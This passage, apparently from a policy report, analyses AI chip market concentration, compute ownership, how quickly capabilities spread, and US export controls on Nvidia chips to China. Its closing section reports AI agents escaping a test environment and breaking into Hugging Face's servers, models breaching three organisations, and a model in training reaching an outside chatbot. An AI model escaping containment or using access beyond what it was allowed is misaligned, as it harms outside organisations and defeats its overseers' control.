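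### Nvidia, Google and other accelerator designers

Estimates of Nvidia's market share vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts it at about 70 percent. Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, counts 108 companies in the business and puts Nvidia's share at 95 percent. The estimates probably differ because they include different chips, since the gap is too large for ordinary measurement error.

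Google's chips could explain much of the difference. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and was their only direct buyer until 2026. A count of chips sold on the open market would leave out TPUs, although they do the same work as Nvidia's chips.

Epoch AI tries to include both by measuring computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's rated speed by that of the H100, the Nvidia chip that AI developers used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these were TPUs, which Google designs itself. The world total was therefore about 20 million, and TPUs made up about a fifth of it.

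These figures are approximate because rated speed is not the same as performance on real work, and most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Its records also start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for everyone else, so they overstate Nvidia's share in the early years.

A new accelerator needs software that developers are willing to use, capacity at TSMC and a supply of high-bandwidth memory, and its designer must pay for much of this before the first sale. Large cloud companies can manage this because they are their own first customers. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that custom chips will go into 27.8 percent of the AI servers shipped in 2026, with shipments growing almost three times as fast as those of general-purpose accelerators. An analyst at KB Securities expects Google to take 37 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2027 and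 Nvidia 38 percent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*.

If this is right, Nvidia's position will weaken considerably, but TSMC's will not, because TSMC also makes the custom chips. A developer that switches from Nvidia's accelerators to Google's still depends on TSMC.

### Compute by owner, country and user

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Compute ownership is still much less concentrated than advanced chipmaking. If Google has 25 percent and the other four share 46 percent, the five contribute between 1,150 and 1,700 to the concentration index, depending on how evenly the 46 percent is split.

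Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the largest hyperscalers, and their share had fallen over time. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad from this figure. It cites one estimate that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. If each were as powerful as an H100, 100,000 of them would add roughly a tenth to China's total but only half a percentage point to its share of the world's.

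All these figures are based on the owner's home country. If an American company builds a data center abroad, the host country's government would have some power over it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also notes that Chinese ownership does not mean ownership by the Chinese state.

The companies that own compute are often not the ones that train models with it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, with a range that Epoch AI considers 90 percent likely to contain the true figure.

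| Developer | Estimated use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, around 30% of the world's total. The rest served other cloud customers, smaller developers, advertising systems, search and other uses. OpenAI probably used the most, but its estimated range overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that Google DeepMind could easily have used more. The largest user among the five had less than three times as much compute as the smallest, so compute alone gave none of them a commanding lead.

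OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Amazon and Google. In 2026, SpaceX also began renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Google and SpaceX, also compete with it.

Keeping up is extremely expensive. By May 2026, worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Peddie gives much lower figures for AI infrastructure, at $375 billion in 2025 and a projected $500 billion in 2026. The gap suggests that analysts disagree about what to count as well as about the totals. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

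Matching OpenAI would also require electricity and buildings. The combined capacity of the data centers OpenAI uses rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power 1.5 million average American homes. OpenAI's computing capacity grew even faster, by about 17 times in two years, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. SpaceXAI, which developed from Elon Musk's xAI, has relied much more than OpenAI on its own data centers, such as Colossus.

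### Turnover at the frontier

Epoch AI found that the lead on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, an average of about once every seven weeks. If each leader had only seven weeks before a rival overtook it, even a year-long halt by the leader would have delayed the frontier by at most seven weeks.

The index probably overstates how vulnerable leaders are to being overtaken. It covers models that outsiders can test, so a developer with a much better internal model could appear to be behind. A very small difference in score can also change the leader. Still, 17 changes of leader are hard to reconcile with the idea that any one company controls the pace of development.

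They are compatible with joint control by a few companies. Entry at the frontier is hard because each new model needs more compute than the last, as well as people who know how to use it. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington security think tank, finds meaningful concentration among both model developers and infrastructure suppliers. It warns that vertical integration and circular financing deals, in which companies invest in their own customers or suppliers, may increase that concentration. But it describes the share of the market that will go to cheap, good-enough models as very uncertain.

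### How quickly capability spreads

Older AI capabilities quickly become available to many more people. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. In late 2024, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. If the lag is four months, a company that keeps its model private has only about that long before people can download a comparable one.

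The true lag may be longer than the measured one because a developer can tune its model to well-known tests, which raises its scores more than its usefulness. A developer can also train a new model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. This makes catching up much cheaper, but someone has to build the better model first, so some followers would slow down if the leaders stopped.

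Better algorithms also make it easier to catch up by reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Estimates of this reduction range from about 3 to 60 times a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that, for models released between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) suggests that the training compute needed to reach a given score on broad tests of ability may fall much faster. A thousandfold reduction would take a little over six years at 3 times a year, but about 20 months at 60 times a year.

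The estimates differ partly because they measure different achievements. A study that measures how well models predict text misses most of the improvement from later stages of training, because models learn to predict text in the first and largest stage. Test scores capture those later improvements, but they also reflect distillation and training for the tests. Model size also affects the estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important inventions save far more compute in large models than in small ones, so there may be no single rate of algorithmic progress.

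For the question of who decides, the high estimates are most relevant to followers and the low ones to leaders. Followers can copy published methods and learn from a leader's answers, but a leader has no better model to copy and can't be certain that the next idea will work.

The price of using models has fallen along with training costs. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of models that matched GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model of late 2022, on a widely used test of knowledge. It fell from $20 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins can reduce prices as well as better algorithms, so these figures don't measure algorithmic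 progress alone. They do show that people who could never train a frontier model can soon afford to use the previous year's abilities.

Newer models can work through a problem at length before answering, and often do better when they have more compute for it. A small developer can therefore get more out of a modest model by running it for longer, which lowers the barrier to building a capable model without paying for an enormous training run. But every run needs compute, so cloud companies still have considerable influence over who can use a capable model at scale. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half to serve users, according to Epoch AI. A person who downloads the best open-weight model gets all its parameters but may not be able to afford the compute for its best answers, especially for thousands of tasks at once.

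### Chinese chip output

China's share of the world's compute is a poor measure of how many chips it could make for itself. SMIC's revenue rose by 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to more than $3 billion, which put its share of the contract chipmaking market only half a percentage point behind Samsung's. But TrendForce attributes the increase to consumer electronics, memory chips and supporting components for AI servers rather than to accelerators, so SMIC could overtake Samsung in revenue and still be unable to replace TSMC.

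CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 4 percent to 10 percent in the year to mid-2026, then slipped to 9 percent in the third quarter. Revenue is a misleading guide to output here. 조 reports that the market's third-quarter revenue was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, though it shipped only about 4 percent more memory, because prices had soared. Counterpoint Research's table lists no Chinese suppliers of high-bandwidth memory.

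Chinese accelerators have made more progress at home than abroad. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed, after tighter US rules interrupted Nvidia's official sales. Huawei's lead was partly due to Nvidia's absence, so it is unclear whether Huawei would have won in open competition. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls were working, and some outside analysts expected more. Even several times that number would have been small compared with the millions of accelerators American companies were installing.

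China's position is therefore strongest in ordinary chips and weakest where AI depends on the most advanced equipment. If its manufacturers closed that gap, the foreign chokepoints and the figures on ownership would matter less, but these market shares are not evidence that they are about to close it.

### Costly entry and rapid spread

The numbers on concentration and the numbers on spread are consistent if "advanced AI" means the frontier in the first and particular abilities in the second. A simple model shows how entry at the frontier can become more expensive every year while any particular ability becomes cheaper.

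Suppose that the leader has 4 times as much compute each year, about the rate at which OpenAI's fleet grew in 2024 and 2025, and that better algorithms make each unit of compute 3 times as productive. The leader's effective compute then grows 12 times a year. A follower with the same algorithms but only a twelfth of the leader's compute is one year behind. More generally, if the follower has a fraction *f* of the leader's compute and effective compute grows *g* times a year, its lag in years is

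log(1/*f*) / log(*g*).

If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year, a follower with about 44 percent of the leader's compute is four months behind. If they improve by a factor of 60, *g* is 240, and the follower needs only 16 percent for the same lag. A follower could therefore stay only months behind even if its share of the world's compute was small and shrinking.

The model overstates how easily followers keep up by assuming that they get new algorithms at once, but it also leaves out distillation, which might let them keep up with even less compute. Still, it explains why both observations can be correct. A follower has to increase its compute as fast as the leader does to stay four months behind, but reproducing last year's best AI model once takes only a twelfth of the compute needed for this year's, or a 240th on the faster estimate.

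Rapid spread threatens control over access to abilities that already exist. Frontier companies still decide which abilities appear first, and they have at least a few months to use them, sell them or prepare others for them. Whether that is long enough to matter depends on what the model can do and, if the earlier argument about diffusion is right, on how quickly anyone can put it to use.

### Market share and discretion

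Market share is a poor guide to how freely a supplier can act. It indicates whether buyers could replace the supplier now, but not how long a competitor would need to expand, whether a government could order the supplier to act differently, or how badly the supplier needs a particular customer.

Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, but four or five customers have provided about half of its data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI. It could refuse to supply a small developer and lose little revenue. Refusing one of its largest customers would do it much more harm, particularly because every hyperscaler now designs its own chips and could speed up that work.

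SK Hynix shows that a company's market share and its discretion can move in opposite directions. Its share of high-bandwidth memory fell from 64 to 50 percent in a year. Over a similar period, the proportion of its sales going to its largest customer, presumably Nvidia, fell from 27 to 14.8 percent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Depending less on one buyer may well have given the company more freedom overall, despite its smaller market share.

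Long contracts, however, leave memory makers less room to choose between customers. Samsung has effectively sold all the high-bandwidth memory it will make in 2027, and SK Hynix has committed more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Both negotiated these deals from a strong position. It is hard to tell how much the contracts now limit them, because neither has disclosed the terms and both state that volumes and delivery dates can change.

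Shortages can also give a supplier more freedom to refuse customers, even if its market share stays the same. TSMC's production lines for AI chips were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. If it had turned one customer away, another would probably have taken the place, and TSMC would have lost little revenue. In a slump, it might have the same share but be unable to afford to refuse anyone.

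Frontier developers may have more discretion than their ownership of hardware implies. Anthropic owns very little of its compute, so suppliers such as Amazon and Google could do it great harm by ending its contracts. That does not mean they choose how Anthropic trains its models, and either would lose a very large customer if it tried to use the threat. Market shares do not show which side would give way in such a dispute.

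CNAS warns that a monopoly could also weaken governments if the provider became too big for the country to let it fail. Officials would have only one company to regulate, but they might not dare to use their legal authority over it.

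## Decisions about chips: governments and semiconductor firms since 2022

Since 2022 the US government has repeatedly restricted what chip firms may sell to China. The firms have redesigned products, lobbied for exceptions and sometimes simply obeyed. These disputes are the best available evidence of who gives way when a government and a dominant supplier disagree.

### How the export controls work

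When the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for an export, its policy on granting licences matters as much as the requirement. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them an unusually good reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they start with no presumption either way. The bureau also keeps a blacklist of particular buyers, called the Entity List.

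Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its performance. The bureau's main measure, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000. The 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Such a threshold gives designers a reason to build a chip just below it.

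US export law does not obviously apply to a chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts that when the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, companies argued that goods never shipped from the United States were not American exports. In 2020 officials stopped TSMC from selling to Huawei by using the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made anywhere if their production relied on American technology. Farrell and Newman say a state needs legal authority over a hub to use it as a chokepoint, and the rule gave the United States that authority over a hub on foreign soil.

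Officials have used these tools to change the status of Nvidia's chips several times.

| Nvidia chip | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Licence required from August 2022, with a presumption of denial |
| A800, H800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Legal until April 2025, then restricted, then licensed from summer 2025 |
| H200 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
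| Blackwell generation | No permission as of November 2026, despite Nvidia's requests |

### The officials behind the 2022 controls

The October 2022 controls began with a few White House officials convinced that computing power would determine who led in AI. Several had previously worked at a Georgetown University think tank or at a commission that recommended chip controls to Congress in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, one of these officials, names Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins as his allies. He says the strongest technical evidence came from a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic, which showed mathematically how models improve with more computation. Research by people at a frontier developer therefore helped bring about the most important government decision on chips.

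The group persuaded Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and President Biden approved the plan by early 2022. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, which Nvidia was about to put into full production. In August, soon after China held large military exercises around Taiwan, officials privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its two best chips in China. The full rule followed on October 7, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

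Accounts of the motive for the controls differ. The legal justification was that China used American chips in military work, including on nuclear weapons. Sullivan had said in September that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), a public conversation at a Washington think tank, an interviewer asked Buchanan whether frontier AI had been the real concern. He said that he had long believed in its importance but would not speak for his colleagues, and that the military facts were reason enough. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, calls the military rationale "a nice lie" and thinks the controls are about economic competition. Ball did not serve in the administration that adopted the controls, so his account is better evidence of how officials saw them in 2025 than of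 the original motive.

The president, Sullivan or perhaps a determined department could have stopped the 2022 rule, but Nvidia, which the rule took by surprise, could not. The group's main achievement was to make the decision happen early. Without the rule, a later government would probably have done something similar, because the argument for controlling chips was already in print and the action against Huawei had shown that the legal method worked. But that government might well have waited until ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, and by then Chinese companies could have bought many more H100s.

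### Nvidia's redesigns and the 2023 revision

Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between its chips to create the A800 and H800, which kept most of their computing power but fell outside the rule. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year. On October 17, 2023, the bureau dropped the test of connection speed, which brought both chips under control. It also limited performance density, or computing power per unit area of silicon, so that designers could not avoid the rule by making chips smaller. Buchanan now says officials should have used that measure in 2022.

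According to a person The Wire China interviewed, the Commerce Department proposed a weaker revision that would have let Nvidia sell something "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the other agencies and the White House rejected it. Nvidia could design chips that fell outside the existing controls, but it could not stop officials from extending the controls to cover them.

Nvidia's lobbying may have worked against it. A former senior Commerce official recalled that the company wanted no export limit at all, and might have had more say over where the limit was set if it had accepted that there would be one. The three largest American makers of chipmaking tools, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, cooperated to some extent and argued for narrow rules. They continued to do a great deal of business in China. So did Nvidia, whose revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024,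 although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew faster.

### Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking tools

An American ban on chipmaking tools achieves little if a Chinese fab can buy equivalent ones from Tokyo Electron in Japan or ASML in the Netherlands. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Biden's officials asked both countries for wider restrictions, and when months of talks produced no agreement, they imposed the American controls alone. In January 2023 Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts in Washington, and by the end of the month both governments had agreed to add restrictions of their own.

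Despite its monopoly, ASML could argue with the Dutch and American governments about export controls but could not overrule them. It needs Dutch licences for its advanced exports, and because its machines contain American parts, Washington could threaten to apply the foreign direct product rule to them.

It is harder to judge whether the Dutch and Japanese governments had a real choice. Kazuto Suzuki, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo, says Japan was willing to lose Chinese profits but not to risk a conflict with the United States. Yet both governments restricted fewer tools and companies than the United States wanted, and disagreed with it about whether their engineers could service machines already in China. They seem to have had little choice about whether to join, but a good deal of choice about how much to restrict. When the United States extended the foreign direct product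 rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted both countries. In July 2026 members of Congress were still questioning officials about the differences, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026).

Buchanan says the more aggressive option would have been to use the rule from the start to ban nearly all chipmaking equipment, whatever the allies thought. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that equipment exports to China doubled after the controls began. If so, the negotiated limits may have affected which tools Chinese fabs bought more than how many they bought.

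### The Diffusion Rule, the H20 and Huang's access to Trump

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. Nvidia publicly called it a "regulatory morass". In May David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called for its removal, and five days later the Commerce Department announced its withdrawal. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Many of Trump's officials already thought the rule restricted American exports too much, so Nvidia's lobbying may not have made much difference.

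Nvidia probably had more influence over decisions about the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. The administration restricted the chip in April 2025, but that summer Trump reversed the decision in return for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales, with similar terms for AMD. By then Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was making his case directly to the president. In August Trump called the H20 "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded much like Nvidia's private talking points.

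Few officials with technical knowledge remained to make the opposite case, which gave a chief executive with access more influence. Trump had fired the National Security Council's senior director for technology in April, and the administration later closed the directorate, which had been central to the Biden controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security had lost at least 30 percent of its staff for export policy and licensing.

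The H20 reversal may also have been part of a trade bargain. After China suspended some rare earth exports, the administration restricted exports of chip-design software in May 2025. It lifted the restriction in July, when China resumed some sales. That month, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) questioned whether officials had imposed the April chip controls as leverage in tariff talks. The public record does not show how much Huang and Beijing each contributed to the reversal.

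The revenue share was also not firmly in place by September 2025. The administration had not written it into a regulation, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had said the company could ship some licensed chips without paying it.

### Permission to sell the H200 and Beijing's refusal

In December 2025, after a meeting with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. A rule published on January 15, 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers or reduce American supply, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. Chips that passed through the United States on the way to China also faced a 25 percent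 tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collected its share when the chips entered the country.

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress the decision would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require export licences for certain chips, Mollenkamp reported in *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The committee's vote could not stop the sales, but a foreign government eventually blocked most of them.

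Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by February 24, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that on July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". The United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers by then. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

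Beijing, however, wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, and it decided case by case whether the chips could enter. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

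Kessler's description soon went out of date. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Even so, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November pending Beijing's approval, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. These figures come from Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

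An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies owned roughly 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 600,000 H200s would have increased their stock by more than half. Under the counterfactual test, Beijing's refusal may have limited Chinese computing power in 2026 more than any new American rule that year.

On November 17 Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips to China. Beijing had already blocked most deliveries, so Nvidia was giving up few of the sales that its own government allowed.

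### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives only the results. It changed course in November 2026, and a supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company headquartered in China or another listed country. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), far too few to train a frontier model.

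The rule took effect on November 19. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Data centers that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The five-country requirement revives part of what the Diffusion Rule was meant to do.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and states that they directed the bureau to issue it. Agencies don't usually distance themselves from their rules in this way. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. It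 also notes that the bureau had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because the bureau thought existing law was insufficient. A court could therefore block the rule.

Huang had left Nvidia the week before, amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Lawyers had long expected a rule like this, and Trump's party had just suffered losses in the midterm elections, so Huang's departure may not be why the rule came out. His influence had also been limited while he was at Nvidia. In August 2025 Trump suggested he might approve a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent, but the administration never granted permission. Even at half performance, the version Nvidia had in mind would have outperformed an H100, according to Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND. In the week the new rule came out, Trump suggested that Blackwell sales might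 be possible in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

### Smuggling and the effect of the controls

Nobody has a reliable count of the restricted chips that reach China. Kessler's written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), describes an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. Although an indictment is only an accusation, this one is hard to reconcile with Huang's earlier assurance that there was no evidence of any diversion. Toolmakers have also broken the rules. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million in a case about illegal shipments of chipmaking equipment.

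Penalties for export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase could reflect more smuggling, better detection or larger fines. Kessler was asking Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, so he had reason to emphasise both his officers' success and how overstretched they were. The bureau had only 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad.

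With so few officials, the bureau relies on companies to investigate their customers. In late 2024, reports emerged that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei. A rule issued the following January presumes that advanced chips made for certain customers need a licence unless the manufacturer or packaging firm can show otherwise. The 2026 rule extends similar duties to data centers. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier cannot claim ignorance if a data center refuses to identify its customers. The weakness of this approach is that the company doing the checking usually profits from the sale.

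The effect of the controls on Chinese AI is even harder to measure. Nvidia claims the controls enriched Huawei without benefiting the United States. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) argued that Nvidia can produce chips at a scale Chinese companies cannot match, so a ban on the H20 would not simply shift demand to those companies. Both could be partly right. If Huawei sells every chip it can make but cannot make enough, the controls help Huawei while leaving China with less computing power overall. That fits Epoch AI's findings that Huawei became China's largest source of new AI computing power in 2025 while Chinese companies' share of the world total declined.

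But those findings do not isolate the effect of the controls. American companies were spending enormous sums on data centers at the time, which would have reduced China's share anyway, and by 2026 the Chinese government was turning away chips that the US government had approved. A shortage of chips also does not lead directly to worse models, because developers can copy methods and rent computing power abroad. Buchanan's defense of the controls is modest. He thinks they give the United States more time, but will have achieved nothing if it fails to use that time.

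### Who gets scarce supply, and when more arrives

Export controls determine who may not buy chips, but chip firms decide which permitted buyers get them first, which can matter a great deal in a shortage. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress replied that it would not affect total revenue because other customers were already waiting for the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She had reason to reassure investors, but if she was right, the rule will change who has the world's accelerators while leaving the total about the same, and Nvidia will choose which customers receive the freed chips.

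Governments sometimes intervene in these choices. For example, the condition that H200 exports must not reduce American supply put American customers ahead of Chinese ones, but it did not rank American customers against each other.

The total supply of chips depends largely on investments that firms made years earlier. In the memory shortage of 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had too little capacity because of their own earlier decisions, not government orders. Had they started more plants in 2023 or 2024, developers could have had more accelerators in 2027. But memory prices had collapsed shortly before, and a firm that builds too much before a slump can lose billions, so the shortage should not be treated as a plan to hold back AI. Governments had more influence over where chips were made than over the total supply. In August 2025, the United States issued a rule that would require Samsung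 and SK Hynix to obtain individual licences to send equipment to their own plants in China.

Nvidia has also used its profits to shape the market it sells to. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. This kind of investment can help a developer grow faster than its rivals, and some of the money returns to Nvidia as sales. A year later Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion, and promised to keep it open, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia has a good reason to keep that promise, because open-weight models create demand for accelerators from customers who don't rent from the largest cloud companies. The purchase also gives Nvidia ownership of a site where many people get models, though anyone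 who already has a model's weights can publish them elsewhere.

### Chip firms as deciders or as instruments

Governments can limit who buys chip firms' products. Nvidia could not keep selling its best chips to China after 2022, and ASML faced limits there too. No firm has openly defied a ban, even though Nvidia became the world's most valuable company during these disputes. But firms still look for the most profitable course the rules allow, and some go beyond the rules. Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with the export limits, while officials fined Applied Materials for violating them. Governments also depend on firms for information about who is buying.

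The evidence suggests that governments make the most consequential decisions about chips when they regard the buyer as a rival. Nvidia won concessions on the H20 and H200 by persuading the US president, but the decision was his. He could change his mind, and another government could refuse the chips.

Most chips never go through export licensing. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power need no export licence to buy accelerators for data centers at home. Nvidia and the memory makers allocate far more supply through commercial contracts than officials do through licences. There is no public sign that anyone in government has told Nvidia whether OpenAI or Anthropic should get its next shipment first. Nvidia makes that choice for now, though the US government might be able to make it under the Defense Production Act.

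## Decisions the frontier developers made themselves

### Choosing who gets a model

Developers ration access to their models much as Nvidia rations its chips. In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and let only organisations it had chosen use it, though no law required this restriction. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page for the programme, lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to be able to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

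All eleven launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing are American, and only one is a bank. Banks outside the programme had to rely on their software suppliers to fix any flaws the partners found. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. The government later used export controls to decide who could have the next version, Mythos 5.

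OpenAI launched a rival programme, Daybreak, on May 11, about five weeks after Glasswing. Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a general model for ordinary work and a "trusted access" version for tasks such as analysing malicious software. In August OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber, designed to refuse fewer risky requests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Companies apply to become partners through a form, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit.

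If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale, attackers could have used it in April. Its refusal therefore passes the counterfactual test, at least for the months before others could offer something similar. But the refusal kept the underlying model from the public only temporarily. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2, which is more widely available, is the same model with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. Vetted security teams and biologists can use more of the model's abilities. So by November the company was mainly deciding which abilities each customer could use.

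### Pauses and a shelved model

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They were looking for information that would help with a task. Over the next five months OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly halted work that they could legally have continued. Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

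| Decision in 2026 | Trigger | Scope | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about the hacking ability of its next model, Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but the largest planned run waited until August 28 |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Followed breaches of three organisations by its models | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks |
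| OpenAI's September pause | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
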